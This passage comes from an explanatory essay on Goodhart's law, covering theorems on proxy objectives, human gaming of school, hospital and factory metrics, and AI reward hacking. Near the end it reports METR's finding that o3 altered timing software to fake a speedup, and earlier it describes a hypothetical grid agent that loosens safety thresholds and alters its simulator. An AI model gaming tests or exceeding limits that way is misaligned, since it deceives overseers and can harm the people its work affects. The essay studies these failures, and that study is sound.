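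The harm also depends on the shared budget. Suppose there is no such budget, so any feature can rise without another falling, and a small increase in any of the n features adds equally to the goal. Someone takes a small step whose straight-line distance from the old state to the new one is d. The best step raises every feature by d/√n, which adds a total of d√n. Someone following a metric with k features raises each of those by d/√k, which adds d√k.

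When the metric includes one feature out of 100, this step achieves 10 per cent of the possible gain. The figure is the same as in the budget example, but here it is a share of an improvement, so the goal still rises. None of the 99 features left out of the metric gets worse.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The square-root model can be described in one short instruction, "maximise the sum of the square roots of all the services", which anyone who could measure the services could follow. Human values may be much less regular, in which case a safe description of them might have to be very long.

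Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to set a lower limit on that length. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward, which is a score for each possible outcome. An outcome can be a whole course of events, but its score doesn't depend on how the agent brought it about. Each outcome also has a true reward between −1 and 1, based on the designer's own values.

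The designer has to choose the proxy before knowing which outcomes the environment will allow. The agent then learns the exact probability of each outcome under every available plan and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare two ways an agent can act in ignorance. In the first, it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's values. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. They call the best average result from this kind of ignorance the "contemporary value", because it is roughly what the designer has before any AI is at work.

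Alternatively, the agent might know the environment perfectly but optimise an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's values. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random neural network would rearrange the world, perhaps beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result of this kind the "primordial value". They assume it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

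They define a catastrophe as an average result below some threshold between these two values. Like Neth's Actual Balance, the gap between the values reflects the idea that the present is better than the state careless optimisation would lead to. This is an assumption of the model.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the grid it has. If the company rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which cause most outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Altering the simulator is gaming, but loosening the thresholds may really reduce outages while creating a risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund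 and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

### The lower bound

Their first theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. D compares the safety threshold, a, with a baseline, q:

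D = a log<sub>2</sub>(a/q) + (1 − a) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated objective. It is small when such an agent almost never achieves anything the designer values.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then

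D = 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(50) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits.

A simplified case in the paper explains the multiplication by a million. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in each one. If one outcome in 100 is safe, raising that chance from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

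The total of 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. That is easy to store but could be hard for a person to convey. If the designer conveyed the values only by saying which of two outcomes was better, each answer would supply at most one bit, so conveying them all would take at least 2.33 million answers.

Reducing the baseline doesn't change the total much, because D depends on the baseline's logarithm. If the baseline fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, D would rise only from 2.33 to 5.64. Attainability matters far more. If the most attainable outcome had a one-in-a-billion chance, the minimum would be 2.33 billion bits.

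Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for a coding agent that runs a company's software. An outcome here is the full record of future requests, data and test logs. They say that one record might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of records, because any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes, which no designer could supply.

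This estimate depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. By Marklund and colleagues' approximation, D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to write one down. If one record in 1,024 were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, even if each record filled a terabyte. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. Safe records might be that rare, since almost every possible string of data is noise, but Marklund and colleagues offer the terabytes only as an illustration.

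### What if values follow patterns?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. It also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the outcome can be achieved.

Independence makes values as hard as possible to describe, but real preferences have patterns. Saying that people need breathable air, for example, rules out an enormous number of outcomes in one sentence. If true value were a weighted sum of 100 features and each weight took ten bits, the weights would take only 1,000 bits. The designer would still have to define each feature, however, and defining something like community well-being could take far more information than the weights.

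Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and relax the assumption in a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into known cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The agent can therefore generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

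The result then depends on how attainability varies within cells. Marklund and colleagues expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, if the environment has no chance events, either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. The cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the example still requires 2.33 million bits.

But if each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the minimum falls to about 3.7 bits. Neither extreme is realistic, and the gap between them shows that we can conclude little from the theorem without evidence about real environments.

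Values also have patterns across cells. If residents prefer clean air in one kind of city, they probably prefer it in others too. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Their argument is strongest if human values are so irregular that knowing many good outcomes barely helps in recognising the next one.

### A metric that is almost completely right

A metric can contain far more information than the bound requires and still be dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study metrics that agree with human values almost everywhere. They call a metric catastrophic if optimising it without limit is certain to reduce true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method.

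One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which allow four settings. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, and 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings that make only one train turn. If both turn, they crash, which has a value of 0. An agent's metric gives the first three settings the right values but gives the crash a value of 1, so the agent chooses the crash.

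This metric is wrong about one setting in four, but in a larger junction the share can be much smaller. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a metric could be right about all but one of them and still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some settings at a perfect 1, a catastrophic metric has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. With 100 perfect settings, that means at least 101 errors, which is still less than one setting in 10,000.

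They prove a similar result for a world that varies continuously. Their metric is the true value function with a very narrow spike added at its worst point, so the metric is highest where true value is lowest. With a few other small adjustments, this metric can pass any test that allows even a tiny rate of disagreement.

Such metrics aren't simple in either sense. The railway metric contains nearly all the information in the true values and adds a mistake. Cross and colleagues admit that the metric with the spike isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural metrics that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. They cite evidence that machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions. This tendency might make an isolated spike less likely, and simplicity would then help to prevent harm.

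*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a less contrived error. In its main example, the proxy equals the true reward everywhere except at an instrumental goal, something useful only as a means to something else. Both rewards are M at the final goal, but the proxy also gives M/20 for being at the instrumental goal. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an unrewarding state before it can try again.

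Suppose the agent can reach the final goal only about once in every 100 steps. Pursuing it earns about M/100 per step on average, while staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20. The agent does best on the proxy by staying there forever, like someone who saves money all their life and never spends any. The agent never reaches the final goal, even though the proxy includes that goal and doesn't undervalue it.

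### The right features with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also study metrics that include every feature people value but may weight them wrongly, like the unweighted sum of traffic speed and park area. Their "tradeoff proxy" always rises when any of these features rises, so it can differ from true value only in how it trades one feature against another.

Suppose the true value of something is 2a + b, where a and b are two of its features, and the metric is a + 2b. The result of maximising the metric depends on how much of one feature must be given up to get more of the other. The table shows the true value reached by maximising this metric, and by maximising one that omits a, under two invented limits.

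| Limit | Best possible value | Metric a + 2b | Metric b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² ≤ 100 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 10 |
| a + b ≤ 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Including a in the metric prevents most of the loss under the curved limit, even with the weights reversed, but none of it under the straight limit. There, adding a unit of b removes one unit of a and scores twice as much, so the optimiser cuts a to zero, just as it would if the metric didn't include it. Straight limits removed the loss in the budget example only because every service was worth the same.

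Cross and colleagues' theorem applies whenever the feasible states are bounded, meaning that no feature can rise or fall without limit. For any point on the Pareto frontier, some tradeoff proxy has its maximum only at that point. The proof constructs one by bending the metric's contour lines around the point so that they don't touch any other feasible state. At worst, therefore, optimising a tradeoff proxy leads to the frontier point that people value least.

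Their example is an AI agent that buys the ingredients and prepares the meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on both features in its metric, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can make a few excellent meals or many poor ones. By the theorem, a metric can always reward higher satisfaction and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

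This sounds contradictory, but an invented case shows how it can happen. Let m be the number of meals in hundreds and s be satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, with m² + s² ≤ 100. The owner's true value is m + 3s. The best plan is about 316 meals with satisfaction at 9.5, which is worth 31.6. Now suppose the agent maximises

m + s²/100.

This metric rises whenever satisfaction rises, but by very little. Raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 adds 0.01, while giving up the five meals needed to do so subtracts 0.05. Higher levels of satisfaction aren't worth the lost meals either. The agent therefore serves 1,000 meals with satisfaction at 0, which is worth 10 to the owner, less than a third of the best possible outcome. It hasn't falsified any data, and the metric includes both things the owner cares about.

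Including every feature offers some protection. A tradeoff proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, so the agent would never pass up a chance to raise satisfaction without lowering another feature, as an agent that counted only meals might. It also wouldn't close the restaurant, an outcome worth nothing to the owner. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if no other feasible state is better or worse than it on every feature at once, which they consider possible but not very natural. If one state is best on every feature, every tradeoff proxy leads there, whatever its weights.

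The theorem is also weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about missing features. In the restaurant, every metric that rises with meals and ignores satisfaction leads to 1,000 meals and no satisfaction. For metrics that include both, Cross and colleagues prove only that some lead to this outcome, and they don't estimate how likely anyone is to choose one of those. An owner who added the two scores, m + s, would end up with about 707 meals and satisfaction at 7.1, an outcome worth 89 per cent as much as the best one.

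## What has been observed when people and AI systems are held to simple metrics?

Researchers have found people gaming metrics and honest workers neglecting what a metric leaves out. Both have happened in schools and hospitals, sometimes under the same policy. But some bonuses did no detectable harm to the work they didn't reward, and under a few, that work improved.

Evidence of gaming is usually firmer than evidence of harm to unmeasured features, because investigators can check a suspicious figure, for example by testing a class again. To find the unmeasured harm, researchers need a second measurement, preferably one that the people under pressure don't know about.

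### Cheating on tests in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who falsified test results in Chicago's public schools. Pupils there took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every spring. Jacob and Levitt had each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000 and studied about 40,000 classes in grades three to seven.

They looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since pupils can't build on knowledge they never had. They ranked each class's average gain against the gains of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

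(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class that ranks in the middle both years gets 0.5, while one that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets about 1.71. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a whole class of weak pupils giving identical correct answers to the last and hardest questions.

Either sign can have an innocent cause. A good teacher may produce a large gain, and pupils who have spent months on fractions may answer the fractions questions alike. In most classes the two signs were largely unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, erratic scores were far more common than the pattern in other classes would predict. Jacob and Levitt attributed this excess to cheating. The excess was between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes a year, depending on how strictly they defined the signs.

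The true rate is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering real answer sheets. It caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time when they corrected six answers for half of a class, and only 4 per cent of the time when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class.

In spring 2002 the school system let researchers retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous spring, except that the figure for randomly chosen classes combines reading and mathematics.

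| Classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average gain across the city was 14.3. In the classes most likely to have cheated, more than half of the apparent gain disappeared, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. This is clearly gaming, but the pupils in the suspected classes had made nearly normal progress, so there is no sign that the cheating had harmed their reading. The pupils in the second row had learned much less than usual, and Jacob and Levitt suspect that weak teachers had cheated to hide this poor progress.

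Cheating also became more common in low-scoring classes when low scores carried penalties. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon made some pupils repeat a grade if they scored too low. By the strictest definition, about 1.1 per cent of classes cheated on any one part of the test. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised that rate by 0.43 percentage points and the policy on repeating a grade raised it by about 0.65. Neither policy had a significant effect in classes one standard deviation above average.

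The same reforms also seem to have shifted honest effort. Jacob's separate study of Chicago, *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), reports that teachers moved away from low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies. A reading retest could not reveal this shift, because if a teacher spends science lessons on reading, the pupils' reading scores are genuine and will hold up when they are retested.

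### Targets in English health care

From 2001 the British government published an annual star rating for each National Health Service organisation in England. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor figures risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results up to 2004 in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. They used Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings, as a rough comparison.

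The reported improvements were large. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an English emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

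Some of this improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to meet the limit. The number of responses normally falls gradually as the minutes pass, but in a corrected record it jumped at eight minutes, which suggests that somebody had reclassified slightly slower responses as on time. Auditors also found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident they could see them within four hours.

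Some of the improvement was probably real. In an independent survey, the share of emergency patients who said they had been seen within the four-hour limit rose from 69 per cent to 77 per cent in the two years to 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96 per cent, which overstated how many patients were seen in time.

The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result. The metric was accurate, because new patients really were seen sooner, but the harm fell on patients it didn't cover. Bevan and Hood still call this gaming, because their definition includes letting performance fall where no target applies.

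There were also strong allegations that some ambulance services had moved their depots from the countryside to towns. This would let ambulances reach more patients within eight minutes but make rural patients wait longer. If the allegations are true, the figures were accurate but rural patients were neglected, much as in the example of the city's wider roads and lost parks.

The figure of 25 patients exists only because the hospital kept incident forms for all its patients, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. A hospital without such forms could have done the same harm and reported only success. Bevan and Hood argue that a government that knows only that its targets were met can't tell good performance from neglect of unmeasured work, compliance that fails to serve the target's purpose, or fabricated data.

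Nobody systematically audited the star-rating figures, so this evidence comes from scattered inquiries. It shows that both gaming and neglect occurred, but not how common each was. The comparison with the rest of Britain can't show how common they were either, because it relies on the same reported waiting times.

### Reported and unreported care in nursing homes

American nursing homes allow a more systematic comparison because inspectors check many aspects of care that the published scores don't cover. In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, began to publish scores for selected aspects of care, such as the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that care then improved on the reported aspects and got worse on the unreported ones.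 It found no evidence that homes had cut their spending on staff or other inputs to quality. This pattern fits a shift of effort towards the reported aspects better than a general decline in care.

A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows how the comparison works. The policy began in six states before it covered the whole country, so homes elsewhere could at first serve as a comparison group. Inspectors visited homes at different times and checked each on about 190 items, only some of which related to the published scores. Lu used their findings for 5,434 homes between January and September 2002 to see whether reported and unreported care changed differently in states that already had the policy.

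Nonprofit homes shifted towards the reported aspects of care as much as profit-making ones did, though one might have expected a charity to protect the care that outsiders find hard to observe. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported aspects.

The study's design can show that quality shifted, but not whether the shift made care better or worse overall. Lu warns that overall care may not have got worse, because the published aspects might be the ones that matter most to residents' health. Other researchers found that the policy had little effect on overall quality, except where homes faced stronger competition.

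Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes improved several core aspects of care for a central inspection, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection was over. The ratings were therefore unlikely to reflect the absolute quality of care, though they still helped to predict which homes were better than others.

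This temporary improvement is closer to gaming than to neglect. The care inspectors saw was real, but the rating was supposed to represent care throughout the year. The finding is also a reason for some caution about Lu's evidence, because inspectors may have seen homes at their best. But preparing for inspectors would not by itself explain why reported and unreported care moved in opposite directions.

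### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

An experiment can go further than these studies because the researchers decide who gets the incentive and when. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, a province in south-eastern China.

The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5 per cent of the items for quality, and didn't record who had made the ones they checked. The researchers hired inspectors to examine every item. The workers didn't know about the inspections or the experiment, so they had no new reason to be careful.

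The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers recorded each worker's normal output and defects for between three and eight hours.
2. They offered a randomly chosen half of the workers a bonus for each item above an hourly target, usually for one working day. The others received only a letter that encouraged them to work hard.
3. The two groups then swapped, so that everyone worked under both conditions.

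The bonus was generous. In one session, workers normally earned 60 to 65 yuan a day, and the average bonus came to 25 yuan.

Output rose by about 26 per cent with the bonus and 9 per cent with the letter alone. Defects, measured as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, averaged 0.9 per cent in the first stage, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus.

At the average rates, a worker who normally makes 1,000 items, each with one possible defect, would produce about 9 defective ones. With the bonus, the same worker would make about 1,256 items, of which about 20 would be defective. Defects would more than double, but good items would rise from 991 to 1,236. Hong and colleagues also found that output net of defects rose, so the bonus produced a real gain even though quality fell.

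The way the factories paid their workers mattered. Some paid a flat hourly wage, and others paid a piece rate, which is a fixed sum for each item.

| | Flat hourly wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output with the letter | 21.1% | 1.2% |
| Rise in output with the bonus | 50.1% | 4.9% |
| Effect of the bonus on the defect rate | 97% higher | No significant change |

The journal version of the study (2018) reports the same contrast, with a statistically significant trade-off between quantity and quality only for workers on flat wages.

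Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their fastest pace, so a further reward had little effect on their speed and gave them little reason to change how carefully they worked. This doesn't show that a piece rate protects quality. The workers may have become somewhat less careful when the factory first began to pay by the item, and the experiment started too long afterwards to detect that change.

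The comparison between the two kinds of factory is also weaker than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the bonus but not the form of basic pay, and the factories made different products. The percentage change in defects needs some caution too. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the recorded hours, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number made no difference to the result.

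### When unrewarded work doesn't suffer

Many other experiments have found no such trade-off. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) describes the evidence that workers neglect unrewarded quality as mixed. According to Hong and colleagues, workers paid a piece rate in that paper's experiment did better work than those paid a flat wage.

One explanation is that people take care when someone might notice poor work. Hossain and List ran a similar bonus experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, using tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment on academic referees, who advise journals on whether to publish a paper. When a journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they worked faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor didn't change. But their reports to the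 papers' authors, who didn't know who the referees were, became slightly shorter.

Researchers need a record of quality to study what happens to it when it isn't rewarded. If workers know that their employer keeps such a record, they have a reason to protect quality even without a bonus, so the cases that are easiest to study may be the ones with the least harm. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by inspecting quality in secret.

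Rewarding some results can also improve others that are not rewarded. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In randomly chosen schools, teachers could earn bonuses if their pupils improved in mathematics and language. After two years, their pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses. They also scored higher in science and social studies, for which there were no bonuses.

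Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for this if work on one task helps with another, as it might with school subjects. A child who reads better can follow a science textbook, and a teacher who settles a class for mathematics may find the next lesson easier to teach.

Another possible reason is that teachers had spare capacity. If they had been working well below their limit, the bonus could draw extra effort from their free time instead of from science lessons. Both explanations predict better science scores at first, but different results under greater pressure. If spare capacity were the only reason, a bonus would start to harm science once teachers had no more time to give, whereas science could keep improving if the subjects help each other.

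The Indian and Chicago results are compatible. The Indian teachers could gain a bonus, while Chicago's schools faced probation and its pupils could be held back. Subjects may also compete more for time in a school where the timetable is already full. But the Indian result covers only four subjects. The researchers could detect an effect on science because they tested it, but the scores would not show whether, for example, pupils had become less curious.

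Harm can also be concentrated in one group. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Fryer and Holden in which researchers paid pupils for academic performance. The payments harmed unrewarded work among low achievers but not high achievers, a difference that an average over all the pupils could have hidden.

### AI systems and a learned score

Developers often train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to produce answers that people like. Asking people to judge every answer would be too slow, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. Its score is a proxy for what people think of the answer.

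Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a system optimises a proxy score too far. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to provide the true score for comparison. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the results, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores.

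The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. One method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the change in the gold score was close to

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score has risen by 1 when d is 2, which is its peak. It is back where it started when d is 4. The peak was higher when the smaller reward model had more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a program sets during training.

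The experiment shows that a learned proxy can go from helpful to harmful as it is optimised harder, but it doesn't show why. Heavy-tailed errors can make the true score rise and then fall, and so can competition for resources, as in the recommendation system that reduced diversity and well-being. Because the gold score is a single number, we can't use it to tell answers that fool the smaller model from answers that improve in one respect and get worse in another. The gold model is also a program, and people might have disagreed with its scores.

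To separate the two problems, a test has to record both whether the system did its task and what else it changed. Leike, Martic and colleagues did this on a very small scale in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), using simple games in which a program moves around a grid. The program receives one score, and the researchers keep a second, hidden score for the behaviour they want.

In one game, a program has to reach a goal quickly, but a box is in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the program could move it back. In another game, the program earns points for tomatoes that appear watered. It can water them or step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered.

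Wedging the box in the corner is a side effect, and stepping onto the special square is gaming. The researchers tried two standard learning programs, and neither handled the games satisfactorily. The games were designed to produce such mistakes, so they show that each kind of failure is possible but not how often it happens elsewhere.

More recent tests of capable AI systems have produced clear evidence of gaming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports several cases found by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster, and in one attempt o3 altered the timing software so that it would always show a fast result. METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks in which it could see how the scoring worked. On a larger set of software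 tasks, where the scoring was usually hidden, it did so in under 1 per cent.

These figures count attempts to get a score without doing the task. If o3 had made the program faster but deleted someone else's files to free memory, its score would have been genuine, so the attempt would not have counted. METR's results therefore can't show whether gaming is more common than this kind of damage.

Side effects should in one respect be easier to study in software than in a hospital or a forest, because researchers can copy a whole computer system before an AI system starts work and compare the copy with the result. The comparison would show every change to the files, but researchers would still have to decide which changes matter, since a working program alters many files that nobody cares about. They would also miss anything that happened outside the copied system, such as an email the AI system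 sent to a customer.

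## Do the two problems need different remedies?

The two problems mostly need different remedies. Checking the figures can stop people from gaming a metric, but it doesn't protect anything the metric leaves out, and protecting those features doesn't stop anyone from faking the figures. Optimising less hard can help with both, if somebody can tell when to stop.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), a guide to designing metrics, similarly distinguishes two tasks for designers, bringing the metric closer to the goal and keeping people from exploiting whatever gap remains. The tasks overlap, since a smaller gap leaves less to exploit, but they require different tools.

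### Making a metric harder to game

An audit compares a reported figure with the facts, as the retests in Chicago did. Auditors can rarely check everything, so they often pick cases at random. Suppose a false record earns a contractor £100 and inspectors check one record in 20. A fine of more than £2,000 then makes falsification unprofitable on average, even if the contractor keeps the £100.

Secrecy works differently because, as Manheim points out, people can't game a metric they don't know about. If they understand the goal, they will work on whatever they expect the metric to cover. But they gradually infer the metric from who gets rewarded, and they may find the secrecy unfair. If they don't understand the goal either, the rewards will look arbitrary and motivate nobody. Secrecy therefore suits a metric that changes after each use, such as an exam with new questions every year.

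Manheim also suggests announcing a set of possible measures in advance but choosing their weights afterwards or at random. Anyone who fakes one measure then risks it counting for little. The drawbacks are that feedback comes late and that random weights match the goal less closely than carefully chosen ones.

A metric is also hard to game if faking a good score takes as much effort as earning one. In an online discussion of Goodhart's law, a former student recalled confessing to a professor that they had passed exams by studying the patterns in past papers. The professor replied that if an exam is good, anyone smart enough to cheat on it could have passed fairly.

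None of this protects anything the metric leaves out. Suppose a delivery firm pays its drivers for each parcel that arrives on time. An auditor rides in every van and confirms that all 1,000 parcels reported as on time really are, but the drivers meet their deadlines by skipping breaks. The figure is accurate but doesn't cover breaks, so the audit gives the firm no reason to change anything.

Choosing measures at random can protect a neglected task, provided a measure of that task could be chosen. In the two-task example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus of 1 on task 1 ended all effort on task 2. Suppose the employer instead tosses a coin after the work is finished to decide which task earns the bonus. Each unit of either task earns an extra 0.5 on average, and a worker who doesn't mind the risk puts 1 unit into each. But the employer must be able to measure task 2, which was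 impossible in the original problem.

### Adding what is missing

The obvious remedy for an omission is to add the missing feature to the metric. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a crude measure, such as the time spent in art classes, would reduce the pressure to abolish them.

A crude metric can still lead to a result close to the best. In a simple example, a city divides 100 units of money between two services, and each produces value equal to the square root of what it receives. An equal split gives the highest total value, 14.1. If the city maximises a metric that covers only one service, all the money goes to that service and the total is 10. If the metric covers both but gives one of them half its proper weight, the city splits the money 80 to 20 and the total is 13.4, or 95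 per cent of the best.

Adding measures helps less against gaming, because each new measure can also be gamed and several measures may share a weakness. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects. The extra tests don't help if pupils cheat, and they take up lesson time.

One contributor to an online debate argued that people who complain about Goodhart's law have usually failed to say what they want. If a car dealer pays staff for each car sold, the staff may sell at a loss, but the dealer could have included profit in the target from the start. A customer who asks a pharmacist for "a good medicine" may have four properties in mind, and shouldn't be surprised if the pharmacist guesses only two. The contributor's advice was to imagine in advance how someone could meet the target in a way you would hate, then add the variable that rules it out. Manheim recommends much the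 same exercise and calls it "pre-gaming".

The usual reply is that the longer list is itself a proxy. To show that a metric led to a bad result, someone needs a standard for judging results, and any standard they write down will also have gaps. One participant in a discussion of this reply imagined giving money to a charity that promises to reduce Covid-19 cases. The charity could lower the official count by bribing people not to report their illness. The donor could ask for fewer real cases instead, but another participant observed that this is probably a means to something else, such as saving lives or helping society. Each goal closer to what the donor finally wants is harder to define. The donor's defender thought the goal could be definite even if nobody could measure it, which may be true but doesn't help anyone who has to write the metric.

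The reply shows that the list will never be complete, but a longer list can still be better than a short one. Including profit stops the staff from selling at a loss, although they might then hide faults from buyers, which the dealer would also have to anticipate. How much a longer list helps depends on what is still missing. A few omissions do little harm if value is a sum of many features, but even one can ruin everything if value is more like a product.

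### Changing the metric along the way

A designer who can't list everything in advance might instead revise the metric as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model. At regular intervals, the human sees what the robot has done and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This isn't enough to guarantee a gain. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before the next check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned feature only to raise a measured one.

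The human can then build the proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity, those where an extra unit of resources adds most to true utility. As long as the robot stays close to its starting point, anything that raises this proxy also raises true utility. In the recommendation system that started at (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivity, so they are the right proxy at first. Once the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), all four features have the same sensitivity, and the human should stop the robot.

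Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add another restriction to guarantee that the process reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers only the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature, and the robot holds all the others constant. The table applies this rule to a recommendation system that starts from a different point. A, B, C and D are again revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, and their squares can total at most 100.

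| Features in the proxy | State (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 4, 5, 7) | 18 |
| A and D | (5.43, 4, 5, 5.43) | 19.86 |
| B and D | (5.43, 4.77, 5, 4.77) | 19.97 |
| A and B | (5.11, 5.11, 5, 4.77) | 19.99 |

No proxy in the table covers more than two features, yet three steps bring utility almost to its maximum of 20.

Neth objects that the method requires measurements that people lacked, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. Any feature might become the most or least sensitive, so the human must be able to measure all of them. Ranking them by sensitivity also requires knowing how each one affects true utility. Someone who knew all this could maximise true utility directly. In the example, the designers left out well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, but without measuring it they couldn't know that D had fallen from 7 to 5.43.

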